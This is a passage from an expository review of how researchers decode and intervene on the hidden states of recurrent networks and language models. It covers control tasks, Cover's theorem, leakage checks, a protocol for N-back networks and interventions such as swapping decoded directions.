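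An LSTM can do better, because its cell state can retain a property that a decoder of the hidden state misses.

A non-recurrent network can retain information about a feature after its output stops reporting it. In *Hidden, not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) studied small autoencoders, networks that compress their input and then reconstruct it. They trained the output layer to stop reporting one feature while the compressed code stayed fixed. The output for that feature fell to almost zero, and it ranked a random input with the feature above one without it only 50.5 per cent of the time, which is about chance. Restoring a single number, the bias of that output, raised this to 81.5 per cent. Much of the information had still been reaching the output unit, but below its threshold.

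### Prefrontal neurons during learning

Stroud and colleagues compared their networks with recordings from 376 neurons in the lateral prefrontal cortex of two monkeys. The recordings began in the animals' first session with the task, so they could show how the coding changed with learning. The monkeys watched the stimuli and received juice after the rewarded combinations, but did not have to respond.

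Between the first and second half of the sessions, the XOR of colour and shape became easier to decode. Width became harder to decode, and so did colour before the shape appeared. Of the three kinds of network that the researchers compared most closely, only those with medium noise and a medium penalty changed in all these ways. With low noise and a low penalty, decoding did not change in the same periods. With high noise and a low penalty, colour became easier to decode before the shape appeared.

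The neurons' firing rates also fell with learning. By the later sessions, colour alone no longer raised them significantly above their level during fixation, although shape still did. Sub-threshold coding would produce this pattern, but the recordings captured only spikes, so they can't show whether the neurons' internal activity still distinguished the colours.

The match is imperfect in other respects. Decoding of the shape fell slightly in the monkeys and rose slightly in the networks, though neither change was significant. The width was also much easier to decode than the other properties at the start, perhaps because thick and thin lines look so different. Declining interest in familiar stimuli could explain some of the fall in firing rates and in the decoding of width, but not why the XOR became easier to decode. The recordings support the view that learning can weaken the brain's representation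 of an irrelevant property. They give more tentative support to the claim that this happens because of noise and the need to limit energy use.

### Starting weights and rich or lazy learning

The starting weights also affect what a network keeps. When Stroud and colleagues set the input weights to zero before training, the colour, the shape and their XOR became decodable as the network learned, but decoding accuracy for the width stayed close to chance. When the input weights started at large random values, everything was easy to decode throughout training.

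Researchers draw a similar contrast between rich and lazy learning. Chou, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, define lazy learning as learning a task without changing the network's internal features, and rich learning as acquiring task-relevant features. They argue that this division is too coarse, because rich networks can go through different stages and end up with differently organised representations. The division still helps predict what happens to task-irrelevant inputs. Large initial weights favour lazy learning, and *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference* (2025) explains that a lazy network relies on its initial random projections of the inputs. It therefore tends to carry irrelevant properties for the same reason an untrained network does.

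Brandon, Chadwick and Pellegrino (2025), in *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds*, compare rich and lazy feedforward networks. Each network received the sine and cosine of two angles and computed an XOR that depended only on the signs of the sines. In rich networks, the weights from the irrelevant cosines were close to zero. Lazy networks projected all four inputs randomly into the hidden layer. Only the rich networks gave correct answers for combinations of angles missing from training.

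But a weight can be small after training only because it started small. Brandon and colleagues also solved a linear version of a related task exactly, and there the weights from the cosines started small and never changed. Without noise, a decoder could still read a cosine from the weak signal that such weights pass on.

A theory of linear recurrent networks makes it possible to work out what happens to a useless input that starts with a larger weight. Fokam, Akpevwoghene and Dawson (2026), in *How Temporal Correlations Shape Memory in Linear Recurrent Neural Networks*, reduce each independent direction of the task to three numbers: an input weight a, a recurrent weight that carries the past forward, and an output weight c. If we set the correlation between the input and the correct answer to zero in their equations, the two outer weights change during training as

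da/dt = −K c² a  and  dc/dt = −K a² c

where K is a positive quantity that depends on the recurrent weight and the inputs. It follows that a² − c² stays constant. If a starts at 0.5 and c at 0.3, the difference of the squares is 0.16, and training ends with c = 0 and a = 0.4. The output has become insensitive to the useless input, but the input still enters the state with four fifths of its original weight. Once c is zero the error no longer depends on a, so training has no reason to reduce it further. A penalty on activity would change this, because it acts on the state directly and would pull a towards zero as well.

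For inputs that do matter to the task, Fokam and colleagues found that remembering past inputs adds variation to the output. Memory is therefore worthwhile only if the task's need for the previous input exceeds what the current input already reveals about it. In one of their examples, the recurrent weight settled at 0.6 when successive inputs were independent and at 0.41 when their correlation was 0.3. At a correlation of 0.6, the network built up some memory during training and then lost it. How much a network retains can therefore depend on the statistics of its inputs as well as on the task.

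### Interference and the N-back networks

The two sets of experiments largely agree once we consider whether keeping irrelevant information puts a network at a disadvantage. The language networks had ample capacity, their pretrained word vectors already contained the information, and the irrelevant property either never varied or did not stop the network from answering correctly. Irrelevant information was just as persistent in Stroud and colleagues' networks when noise and the penalty on activity were low. It faded when noise, the activity penalty or a shortage of hidden units made keeping it a disadvantage. The evidence on hidden units is the weakest of the three because it comes from a single artificial task.

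The N-back results fit this account only in part. For the networks that trained on all three properties, location, like the early colour, was useless at one time but needed at another. Work on networks that switch between tasks gives mixed results for such properties. In *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks* (2025), a recurrent network judged either the colour or the motion of a stimulus, depending on the context. Linear decoding showed that motion was represented as strongly on colour trials as on motion trials. In a similar task, *RNNs perform task computations by dynamically warping neural representations* reports that the irrelevant input's influence on the network's state had dropped significantly by the time of the response. The two studies measured the state in different ways, so their results may not conflict.

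The networks that Lei and colleagues trained on a single property are harder to explain, because they mostly failed to preserve the irrelevant properties despite having plenty of units. Interference between properties is one possible reason. Samanta and colleagues found that training an autoencoder could weaken a feature even when the loss excluded that feature's output. The autoencoder squeezed 16 features into four numbers, so the features had to share directions, and variation in one feature caused errors in reconstructing others. Training can reduce those errors by weakening the first feature.

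In the N-back networks, the layer that compresses the ResNet50 output could create a similar conflict. If a shift in location changes this layer's output in much the same way as a change of category, training on category alone could favor suppressing location. A network that also has to solve the location task must keep the two distinct. Giving the compression layer more outputs and retraining the single-property networks would test this explanation. If interference is the cause, the irrelevant properties should become easier to decode. A test of the opposite prediction would add noise or a penalty on activity to the networks trained on all three properties. Location should then become harder to decode on category trials while performance on both tasks stays high.

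## Tests that separate the stored code from the decoder's own work

Changing a network's training can show why its hidden state carries a property, but the experiment still relies on a decoder, which must itself be trained. The decoder may memorise its training examples or exploit a correlation between the old object and the new one. It may also miss information because it was trained on hidden states from the wrong step. Researchers can leave the network as it is and check for each problem by changing the decoder's labels, its training examples or the step at which it reads the hidden state.

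### Random labels and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a decoder can memorise. They decoded each word's part of speech from ELMo, a language model built from bidirectional LSTMs. Decoders do this very well, but one could succeed just by recognising each word and memorising its usual tag. The check has three steps:

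1. Give every word in the vocabulary one of the 45 tags at random, so that "cat" might be tag 17 wherever it appears.
2. Train a new decoder of the same kind to predict the random tags from the same hidden states.
3. Subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real tags.

Hewitt and Liang call the random version a "control task" and the difference "selectivity". The random tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a decoder can predict them only by identifying each word and memorising its tag.

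| Decoder | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, limited to 10 intermediate values | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All four decoders are about equally accurate on the real tags, but the large non-linear one is almost as accurate on random tags, so its 97.3 per cent accuracy on the real tags is weak evidence that the states encode grammar. Cutting its hidden layer to ten units barely reduced its accuracy on the real tags but made it much worse at memorising random ones. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and was the most popular way to restrain such decoders, did not reliably help.

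These results favour the linear decoders that Lei and colleagues used on their N-back networks. But linear decoders can memorise too, as their high score of 71.2 per cent on arbitrary tags shows.

### States that support random labels

Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) found in *Probing via Prompting* that accuracy on random labels depends partly on the model being decoded, contrary to the assumption behind selectivity that it depends only on the decoder. They ran a similar control task on GPT-2 and on a copy of it with random weights. A linear decoder's accuracy on the random tags fell from 48.8 per cent on the trained model to 35.8 per cent on the untrained copy, and a small neural network's fell from 69.6 to 45.7 per cent. The trained model's states made arbitrary tags easier to learn, presumably because they made individual words easier to tell apart.

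Hewitt and Liang used the same kind of linear decoder on ELMo's first and second layers. Accuracy was lower on the second layer, by 0.6 points for the real tags and 6 points for the random ones. Since the kind of decoder didn't change, the difference must come from the states. They suggest that each word's identity is easier to access in the first layer.

Low selectivity can therefore mean either that the decoder is powerful or that the states keep the items well apart. Selectivity is most useful for comparing different states with the same decoder. The linear decoder had a selectivity of 40.8 points on the trained GPT-2 and 3.1 on the random copy. Using selectivity to choose between decoders is riskier. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, the method with the lowest selectivity also learned least from the random model, which ought to count in its favour.

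To build a control task for an N-back network, a researcher needs items that recur across trials, as words recur across sentences. The natural items are the 32 combinations of eight identities and four locations, because randomly labelling the four locations alone would only rename them. Each combination gets a random label, so chair A at the top left might get label 3 and chair B at the top left label 1. How well a linear decoder can learn these labels depends heavily on how the network arranges its states.

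### Thirty-two points in 256 dimensions

Suppose we average a GRU's hidden states over all trials with the same combination of identity and location. This gives 32 points in a 256-dimensional space. There are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, ways to divide 32 points into two labelled groups, and "bottom left" against "anywhere else" is one of them. How many of these divisions can a linear decoder make?

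Thomas Cover answered the general question in 1965. The answer requires the points to be in general position, which Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, defines for a space of N dimensions as any N or fewer of them being linearly independent. A flat boundary through the origin can then divide p points in

C(p, N) = 2 × [ (p−1 choose 0) + (p−1 choose 1) + … + (p−1 choose N−1) ]

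ways. If p is no larger than N, the bracket contains every non-zero binomial coefficient for p−1, and these add up to 2ᵖ⁻¹. The total is then 2ᵖ, which is every possible division. With 32 points and 256 dimensions, a linear decoder can therefore learn any labelling at all. The reason is simple: asking for a score of +1 or −1 at each point gives 32 equations for 256 unknown weights, and if the points are linearly independent, the equations always have a solution.

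A linear decoder could therefore separate "bottom left" from the other locations even if the network had no separate code for location and put each combination at an arbitrary point. The state would still contain information about location, because different combinations would produce different states. But the decoder, not the network, would be grouping the eight "bottom left" points. Ordinary cross-validation would not reveal this, because a random split of the trials leaves every combination in both the training data and the test data.

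The result changes if the network does have separate codes, so that each state is the sum of an identity vector and a location vector. A linear decoder's score is then also a sum, of one number for the identity and one for the location. The decoder therefore has 8 + 4 − 1 = 11 free numbers instead of 32. (We subtract one because adding a constant to all the identity numbers and subtracting it from all the location numbers changes nothing.) Putting N = 11 into the formula gives an upper limit of about 152 million divisions, or 3.5 per cent of the total. The 32 points are no longer in general position, and a linear decoder cannot produce most random labellings.

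We would therefore learn more about the network than about the decoder by assigning random labels to the 32 combinations. If the decoder could learn the random labels, the states would be spread in many directions, and selectivity would be close to zero even though the states contained the location. If it could learn the real locations but not the random labels, the states would be more like a sum of separate parts.

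### Variation within each combination

Cover's result is about points, but each combination produces many different states because the viewing angle and the other objects in the sequence vary. A decoder that works on the average state for each combination may fail on many individual trials.

Suppose the 32 averages are at right angles to one another and each is one unit from the origin. The best decoder for an arbitrary labelling that puts half the combinations in each group adds up all 32 directions, each with a plus or minus sign. It scores +1 or −1 at the averages, but it also picks up the variation along all 32 directions, which makes the standard deviation √32, or about 5.7, times as large as along a single direction. If a separate location code moves the state by +1 or −1 along one direction, its decoder picks up only the variation along that direction.

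| Standard deviation in each direction | Arbitrary labelling of 32 combinations | Separate location code |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | about 96% | almost 100% |
| 0.3 | about 72% | over 99.9% |

High accuracy despite a lot of variation is thus better evidence of an organised code than high accuracy on nearly identical states. But the calculation assumes that the variation is equal in all directions. If it were confined to, say, 100 of the 256 directions, the decoder could use only the other 156, where the 32 averages might still be linearly independent. This is a real possibility at the first step in a network that runs without noise, because only the viewing angle varies within a combination at that step.

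### Leaving out combinations

A more direct test is to fit the decoder on some combinations of object and location and test it on others, which neuroscientists call cross-condition generalisation. If the network has a separate code for location, a decoder trained to tell left from right with chairs should also work with cars.

A network might have four hidden units, each active for only one combination: chair left, chair right, car left or car right. A decoder with weights (1, −1, 1, −1) separates left from right perfectly. But if the decoder learns from chairs alone, the two car units never vary, so their weights stay at zero. It then gives every car the same score and performs at chance. In a different network, one unit might be +1 for left and −1 for right, whatever the object. A decoder that learned from chairs would then work for cars without further training.

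This difference also occurs in real brains. Fascianelli, Battista and colleagues (2024), in *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks*, recorded from the prefrontal cortex of two monkeys trained on a rule-based task, in which a visual cue signalled whether to repeat the previous choice or switch. In one monkey, linear decoders could recover the rule while the cue was on the screen, but decoders trained on some conditions performed at chance on others until the cue had disappeared. In the other monkey, the decoders generalised while the cue was still visible, although both animals performed the task equally well.

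Learning can produce this kind of generalisation. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* describes a test with two sets of coloured stimuli, blue and green in one and pink and khaki in the other, where the colour indicated the context. By the end of learning, a decoder trained to tell the contexts apart in one set also worked on the other. Individual neurons' preferences in the two sets were not significantly correlated at first (r = −0.15), but they were after learning (r = 0.37).

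For an N-back network, leaving out a single identity would be too easy a test, because chair B may evoke nearly the same state as chair A. A better test would be to leave out a whole category, fit the location decoder on the six objects from the other three categories, and repeat this for each category.

Success on the omitted objects would show that location has a similar format across objects, but not that the recurrent network created that format. The pretrained image-recognition stage may already encode location separately from identity, and random weights can preserve much of that arrangement, so the untrained-network baseline is still necessary. Failure would be evidence against a separate location code, but not against storage. The network might store location jointly with identity, as in the four-unit example, and a joint code might even help it track which object was where.

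### What the later inputs give away

To test for retention, a researcher has to decode the object after it has disappeared and others have appeared. By then, the new object, the response or the task cue may reveal something about the old object, a problem that doesn't arise at the first step.

N-back tasks almost guarantee such a correlation, because some of the objects have to match. If half the comparisons in a 2-back task with four categories are matches, a decoder that reads only the new object's category will identify the old category correctly half the time, when chance is 25 per cent. Removing the match trials still leaves a correlation, because the decoder can learn to rule out the new object's category and choose among the other three, for an expected accuracy of 33 per cent. The correlation disappears only if every pairing of old and new categories is equally frequent, so that a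 quarter of the comparisons are matches.

The network's response also carries information about the old object. If the network answers "match" on a category trial and the new object is a chair, the old object was one of the two chairs, so a decoder can guess its identity correctly half the time instead of one time in eight. The network needed the old object's category to make the comparison, but it could have discarded the identity long before. To remove this artefact, the researcher can compare only trials with the same new object and the same response, and test whether the decoder can still identify which chair came earlier.

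Location on category trials is a less confounded case. If the trial-generating software draws each object's location independently of everything else, the later objects and the correct response contain no information about the first object's location. Lei and colleagues do not report whether their trials met this condition.

If a researcher pools trials from several tasks, the task cue can raise decoding accuracy. The network receives the cue at every step, so a linear decoder can easily recover the task. If chairs are more frequent in one task than in another, the task then helps to predict the category. Fitting and testing the decoder within a single task removes the problem, because the cue is constant.

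A more general check works even when the researcher can't remove every correlation. The researcher fits a baseline decoder to the possible sources of leakage (the later objects, the task, the step and the response) and a second decoder to the same variables plus the hidden state. Only the second decoder's improvement over the baseline counts as evidence about the state. The baseline needs a separate input for each combination of new object and response, because a "match" response reveals the old object's category only in combination with the new object's category.

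### Control labels tied to position

A hidden state often reveals how far the sequence has progressed, and position alone can predict a label. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, faced this problem in two language models that write out their reasoning before answering. They copied single hidden states from the written reasoning into a run in which the model had to answer at once, and labelled each state by whether the model then gave the right answer. A linear decoder predicted these labels well, but a decoder might do this from position alone, because states from early in the reasoning led to right answers more often than later ones.

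Mehrafarin and Konstas adapted the control task by assigning labels to positions instead of words:

- The origin control gives all the states at one position the same random label. A decoder can predict it only by recognising the position.
- The within-position control shuffles the real labels among the states at each position. Every position keeps its success rate, but the label no longer has any connection to the particular state.

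They scored the decoders by the probability that a decoder ranks a randomly chosen successful state above a randomly chosen unsuccessful one, so 0.5 is chance. The averages over 25 reasoning tasks were:

| Labels | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| Random for each position | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Shuffled within each position | 0.552 | 0.532 |

Position predicts success, since the decoders scored above 0.5 even with shuffled labels, but it explains only a small part of their performance on the real labels. One clear failure doesn't show in the averages, which is that the decoder for Qwen scored only 0.524 on the real labels of a causal judgement task, slightly less than on the random position labels.

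The researchers also kept all the states from each question in the same set when they split the data. Neighbouring states in a chain of reasoning are very similar, so a decoder trained on some of them may classify the rest correctly because of that similarity. N-back trials need the same precaution because the states at steps 3 and 4 contain traces of many of the same pictures.

On an N-back network, the within-position control would mean shuffling the location labels among states from the same step of the same task, then refitting the decoder. The shuffled labels have the same frequencies as the real ones, so the control accounts for the high baseline of one-versus-rest decoders. However, shuffling breaks every link between the state and the label, so better decoding on the real labels shows only that something in the state varies with location. That could be another property correlated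 with location.

Each of these comparisons involves a difference between two accuracies, each with its own sampling error. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) prove in *On the data requirements of probing* that the guaranteed margin of error is twice as wide for a control-task difference as for a single accuracy. Because the margin shrinks with the square root of the number of training examples, the difference needs four times as many examples for the same guarantee.

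Their formula is less helpful for choosing the number of training examples. In one case, they recommend 40,000 for a margin of five percentage points with 4,096 features. But they count the possible decoders as 2³² × 4,097, when 4,097 weights with 2³² possible values each give (2³²)⁴⁰⁹⁷. With the corrected count, the formula gives more than 70 million examples. An N-back researcher can generate new trials at will, so it is more practical to repeat the whole comparison on fresh trials and see how much the difference varies.

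### Lost information and moved codes

A decoder can miss information as well as overstate it. If it was trained on data from one moment or condition, it may fail at another even though the information is still there.

*Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* shows how to estimate the two effects separately. The agent uses a 64-unit LSTM to steer a simulated drone past moving aircraft. The researchers ran each flight twice from the same starting conditions, once without interruption and once with an outside controller briefly taking over. They fitted linear probes to the hidden states from 250 uninterrupted flights and tested them on 250 others. A score of 1 meant perfect prediction, and 0 meant the probe did no better than always guessing the average. Without interruptions, the probes recovered the drone's current position with scores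 of 0.80 to 0.86.

The researchers used two measures to tell lost information from a changed code. The corrected gap subtracts an estimate of how much the code changed, based on the extra error when the old probe is applied to the interrupted states. The within-arm gap avoids the mismatch between the old probe and the changed code by fitting a separate probe to each kind of flight and comparing the probes' scores.

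Suppose the original probe scores 0.80 on uninterrupted flights and 0.50 on interrupted ones, and a new probe fitted to the interrupted flights scores 0.72. The new probe recovers 0.22 of the 0.30 drop, so that part was due to a change in the code. The remaining 0.08 reflects information that a linear probe can no longer read.

In the experiment, most of the corrected gaps were positive between 15 and 60 steps after the agent regained control, so the changed code did not explain the whole drop. The gaps were generally largest for the agent's choice of action and for past conditions, and smaller for current ones. This makes sense because the drone can observe its present surroundings again but not its past ones. Similarly, once an object has gone, an N-back network can't recover its old location from later pictures.

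The researchers warn that lower scores don't prove that the information is permanently lost, and they recommend trying non-linear probes. The two flights also follow different paths after the interruption. If the interrupted flights put the drone in situations where its position is harder to work out, the probe's score will fall even if the memory is intact.

The code also changed over time in the N-back networks. Lei and colleagues fitted decoders to newly arrived objects, and these decoders worked poorly at later steps until the researchers rotated them.

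A code can also shrink without moving. *RNNs perform task computations by dynamically warping neural representations* describes networks in which the geometry of the two stored items stayed stable during the delay, but recalling one item compressed the representation of the other. A refitted decoder can still read a compressed code perfectly if there is no noise, so accuracy alone may not reveal the change. Measuring the distance between the average states for two locations, relative to the variation around each average, would reveal it. In an LSTM, the output gate can keep some of the cell state's content out of the hidden state, so the researcher should also read the cell state.

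### A protocol for an N-back network

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a GRU trained on all nine tasks retains the first object's location on category trials. The controls could go in this order:

1. Generate category trials in which each object's location is independent of its identity and of all the other objects, and split the data by trial. Predict the first location from the later objects, the step and the response alone. If adding the hidden state doesn't improve the prediction, decoding provides no evidence of storage.
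2. Fit a new linear decoder at every step after the first object has gone, and compare it with decoders fitted to shuffled labels from the same step. If the real labels give no advantage, the location is not linearly decodable at that step.
3. If the linear decoders fail, try small non-linear ones, again with shuffled labels for comparison. Failure here too would be much stronger evidence that the network has lost the location.
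4. If the linear decoders succeed, give the 32 combinations of identity and location random labels and fit the decoders again. If they learn these labels as well as the real locations, their success on familiar combinations is not evidence of a separate location code.
5. Fit the location decoder on three categories and test it on the fourth. Chance performance counts against a separate stored code for location, although the network may still store location and identity jointly.
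6. Repeat the successful tests on several untrained copies of the network. If these do equally well, the trained network still retains the location, but there is no evidence that training caused it to do so.

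## Interventions and behaviour as evidence of use

An N-back network could pass every test in this protocol even if its answers on category trials did not depend on the retained location. In a small linear network, for example, the state can carry information that a decoder reads perfectly but that never affects the output.

### Information that never reaches the output

Take a recurrent network without a squashing function or biases:

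h(t+1) = A h(t) + B x(t)
y(t) = C h(t)

The state h has N units. A carries it forward, B brings in the input and C is the readout. Now add a vector v to the state at some step and leave the inputs as they were. One step later the state differs by A v, two steps later by A² v, and k steps later the output differs by C Aᵏ v. So v has no effect on any output, now or later, exactly when

C Aᵏ v = 0 for every k from 0 to N−1

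Higher powers need no separate check because Aᴺ is a weighted sum of the lower ones (the Cayley–Hamilton theorem). Control engineers call such a component of the state "unobservable" because nobody could infer it from the output. A decoder can still recover the component because it reads the state directly.

Suppose a network has two units, each of which keeps 90 per cent of its value at every step. At the first step, unit 1 receives +1 for a chair or −1 for a car, and unit 2 receives +1 for left or −1 for right. No further inputs arrive. The task is to report the category, and the readout uses only unit 1, so C = (1, 0). For the location direction v = (0, 1), both C v and C A v are zero, and these are the only conditions to check in a network with two units. A decoder that uses the sign of unit 2 always identifies the location correctly, even though the location never affects the network's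 answer.

Adding a weak connection that passes 10 per cent of unit 2's value to unit 1 at each step leaves C v at zero, so changing the location still has no immediate effect on the output. But C A v is now 0.1, and the effect k steps later is 0.1 × k × 0.9ᵏ⁻¹.

| Steps later | Category's contribution to the output | Location's contribution, no connection | Location's contribution, with the connection |
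|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | ±0.90 | 0 | ±0.10 |
| 3 | ±0.73 | 0 | ±0.24 |
| 9 | ±0.39 | 0 | ±0.39 |
| 12 | ±0.28 | 0 | ±0.38 |

For the first eight steps the sign of the output is still right, so the disturbance doesn't change the network's score. After 12 steps, a chair on the right gives 0.28 − 0.38 = −0.10, and the network answers "car". It is now wrong about every chair on the right and every car on the left. The location affects the output but doesn't help with the task, and resetting unit 2 to zero at the start would make every answer correct again. So a property can influence the output without the network using it. If the network uses a property, removing that property should make performance worse, as Harding's criterion of use also requires.

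The network's state still contains the category after 12 steps. A linear decoder with weights of 1 and −1.33 subtracts the disturbance and recovers the category correctly every time, while the network's own readout is correct only half the time.

In a linear network with 256 units and three outputs, the condition that a change along direction v never affects the outputs amounts to 768 equations for the 256 numbers in v. With random weights, only v = 0 would normally satisfy them all, so very few directions stay idle forever. But an N-back trial has only six pictures, so a change at the first step can affect only six sets of three outputs. This gives 18 equations, and at least 238 independent directions satisfy all of them.

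In a non-linear network, the effect of adding v also depends on the state it is added to. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, define a "behavioural null-space" for this case as the changes that leave the output the same for every state in a chosen set. A direction may be in the null-space for one task's states but not for another's.

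### Stored associations that a network fails to retrieve

A trained recurrent network can also hold information it needs and fail to use it. Aquino-Michaels (2026), in *The Orthogonalized Read Is a Removable Training Scaffold for Recurrent Memory*, studied small mLSTMs, a variant of the LSTM whose memory is a matrix. To store a key-value pair, the network multiplies the key vector by the value vector and adds the result to the matrix. To retrieve the value, it multiplies the matrix by a query vector. The networks saw sequences of 512 symbols in which pairs were mixed with irrelevant symbols, and had to return the value paired with a queried key.

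Accuracy on this task typically stays at chance, about 3 per cent, for hundreds of training steps or more and then rises sharply above 90 per cent. Some runs never reach that level within the training budget. Aquino-Michaels examined the memories of these failed networks. He multiplied the memory matrix by the network's own stored key for a pair and fitted a linear decoder to predict the value from the result. The control used a key from a different pair in the same sequence. Some of the networks had a modified read step, which rescales the matrix so that a few strong patterns don't dominate it.

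| Networks | Recall accuracy | Decoder, right key | Decoder, wrong key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed, standard (13) | 3–14% | 52.3% | 5.2% |
| Failed, modified read (7) | about 3% | 52.3% | 4.8% |
| Solved, standard (3) | 93.3% | 88.4% | 5.0% |
| Solved, modified read (9) | 97.1% | 98.3% | 5.0% |

The failed networks thus held about half of the associations in linearly decodable form but could retrieve almost none of them. Aquino-Michaels concludes that they had not learned to read their memory. The information was relevant to the task, so a network can fail to use information that is both decodable and relevant.

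The 52 per cent figure may overstate what the matrix holds. The decoder succeeded only with a key taken from the position of the value, where the network has already mixed the key and value together. That key may therefore contain information about the value. The wrong-key control doesn't rule this out, because a wrong key would contain information about the wrong value. Applying the right key to the memory of a different sequence would show how much of the decoder's accuracy comes from the key alone.

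Aquino-Michaels also tried a causal test, replacing the network's query with the stored key. This should have left recall intact in the solved networks, but recall fell from 93–97 per cent to 19–40 per cent. Because the substitution disrupts retrieval even in networks where it works, the test can't show whether a failed network would succeed with a better query.

### Interference in N-back performance

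*Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (Gong, October 2026) reported a similar gap in the N-back task itself. Gong tested 15 language models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters on sequences of 24 letters. Some letters were lures, meaning they repeated an earlier letter at the wrong distance, such as three places back in a 2-back task. In the 2-back task, the median model answered "match" to 79 per cent of lures one place off, but to only 4 per cent of other non-matches.

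The models' activity contained the information needed to avoid these errors. Gong measured how often a randomly chosen match scored higher than a randomly chosen lure, where 0.5 is chance. The models' own preference for "match" reached a median of 0.63 in the 2-back task and 0.58 in the 3-back task, while linear probes reached 1.00 and 0.98. When a model wrongly accepted a lure, the probe still identified it correctly 95 per cent of the time in the 2-back task and 86 per cent in the 3-back task.

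To find out what was going wrong, Gong halved the component of the models' activity that identified each earlier letter, except the letter N places back, for each comparison. Performance improved in 42 of 43 combinations of model and N. The median gain was 0.60 in d′, which measures how far apart a model's responses to matches and non-matches lie, in units of their spread. In the 2-back and 3-back tasks, the median rate of false "match" responses fell from 23 to 9 per cent, while the rate of correct "match" responses hardly changed. Removing a random set of directions of the same size had almost no effect on d′ (−0.03), and removing the target letter's component instead lowered it by 1.54.

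The other letters therefore affect the answer and make it worse, as unit 2 does once it has its connection. Each letter is the target of some other comparison, so the other letters are irrelevant only to the current one, and the models can't simply discard them.

These models are transformers, which can look back at every earlier letter and don't have to carry it forward in a state. Gong also trained several recurrent networks on the same sequences. With 512 numbers in the state, an LSTM and a linear recurrent unit (LRU) solved the task for every N from 1 to 6, with d′ of at least 7.9. With 32 numbers, the LSTM's d′ fell from 8.2 to 1.8 as N rose, while the LRU's barely fell. For a selective state-space model, a recurrent design whose gating depends on the input, d′ fell from 8.2 to 2.9 even with the larger state. Gong measured only the behaviour of these recurrent networks, so we don't know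 whether the weaker ones lost the letters or kept them but failed to read them out.

### Shifting, erasing and swapping

Gong's experiment is an intervention because it changes the model's internal activity, lets the model continue and measures the effect on its output. Researchers who start from a decoder mostly use one of three kinds of intervention. The two-unit decoder for "bottom left" from the beginning can illustrate each kind. It had w = (1, 2) and b = −0.1, and gave the state h = (0.8, −0.3) a score of 0.1.

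*Shifting* moves the state along the decoder's weight vector: h′ = h + αw. A negative α lowers the decoder's score, and if its magnitude is large enough, the state crosses the decision boundary and the decoder no longer predicts "bottom left".

*Erasing* removes whatever the state contains along that vector:

h′ = h − (w·h / ‖w‖²) w

Every state then gets the same score, b, and the decoder can't tell them apart.

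*Swapping* replaces that component with the one from another trial, the donor:

h′ = h + ((w·h_donor − w·h) / ‖w‖²) w

| Intervention | New state | Decoder's score |
|---|---|---|
| None | (0.8, −0.3) | 0.1 |
| Shift with α = −0.1 | (0.7, −0.5) | −0.4 |
| Erasure | (0.76, −0.38) | −0.1 |
| Swap with the donor (0.2, −0.6) | (0.56, −0.78) | −1.1 |

A swap sets the score to exactly what it was on the donor trial, so the network's own states determine the size of the change, not the researcher's choice of α. For a property with several values, the same procedure applies to all the directions its decoders use.

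Belinkov summarises conflicting results from the first two methods. In 2018, Giulianelli and colleagues used a decoder for grammatical number to adjust the states of a language model. This had little effect on its predictions in general but improved them on sentences that test subject-verb agreement. They concluded that decoders can find features that a model uses. In 2021, Elazar and colleagues introduced "amnesic probing", which erases a property and measures how much worse the model becomes at its original task. One erasure is seldom enough, because a new decoder may find the property in another direction, so they repeatedly fitted a decoder and erased the direction it found. High decoding accuracy did not reliably predict a large loss of performance, and they concluded that the features decoders find are not always ones the model uses. Both conclusions can be true, since a model may use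 some of its decodable properties and not others.

Swaps allow more specific predictions. In *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025) tested GRUs and LSTMs that saw between 1 and 20 symbols and then had to produce the same number of response symbols. If a network uses an internal count, replacing that count with one from another trial should make the network produce the number of responses that the new count requires. The researchers searched for directions that made such swaps work, and counted a swap as successful only if every later response symbol and the end marker were correct.

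In an LSTM with 20 units, two units followed the count closely, but swapping both produced the predicted behaviour only 39.9 per cent of the time, and the errors showed no consistent pattern. Swapping along a single direction that the researchers had fitted for this purpose succeeded 82.6 per cent of the time. A strong correlation with the count therefore didn't identify the part of the state that controlled the responses.

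But when the directions are fitted to the desired behaviour, the fitting itself may account for some of the success. In a version of the task where the same symbol was used for both the display and the response, flexible linear fits succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time for two different accounts of how GRUs count. One account has a single count that goes up and then down, and the other has two counts that both go up. The fits could support both because the single count equals the difference between the other two. A successful swap can therefore show that a network's behaviour depends on some information without showing which algorithm uses it.

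The timing of an intervention matters in a recurrent network because, while an object is still in the input, the network can restore a property that the researcher has just erased. Once the object has gone, it can affect a GRU's later answers only through the hidden state. An LSTM also has a cell state, so Grant, Goodman and McClelland swapped the hidden and cell states together.

### Changing a Sokoban agent's plans

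Bush and colleagues found that a decoded property affected a recurrent agent's behaviour over many steps in the box-pushing game Sokoban. They designed levels with a short route and a long route to the same goal, where the agent normally takes the short one. At each step, they added the decoder's vector for "the agent will never step here" to the cell state at squares on the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. They counted the intervention as a success only if the agent then solved the whole level by the long route. In a second set of levels, they did the same for the route along which the agent pushes a box.

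They ran 200 levels of each type and repeated everything with random vectors of similar length:

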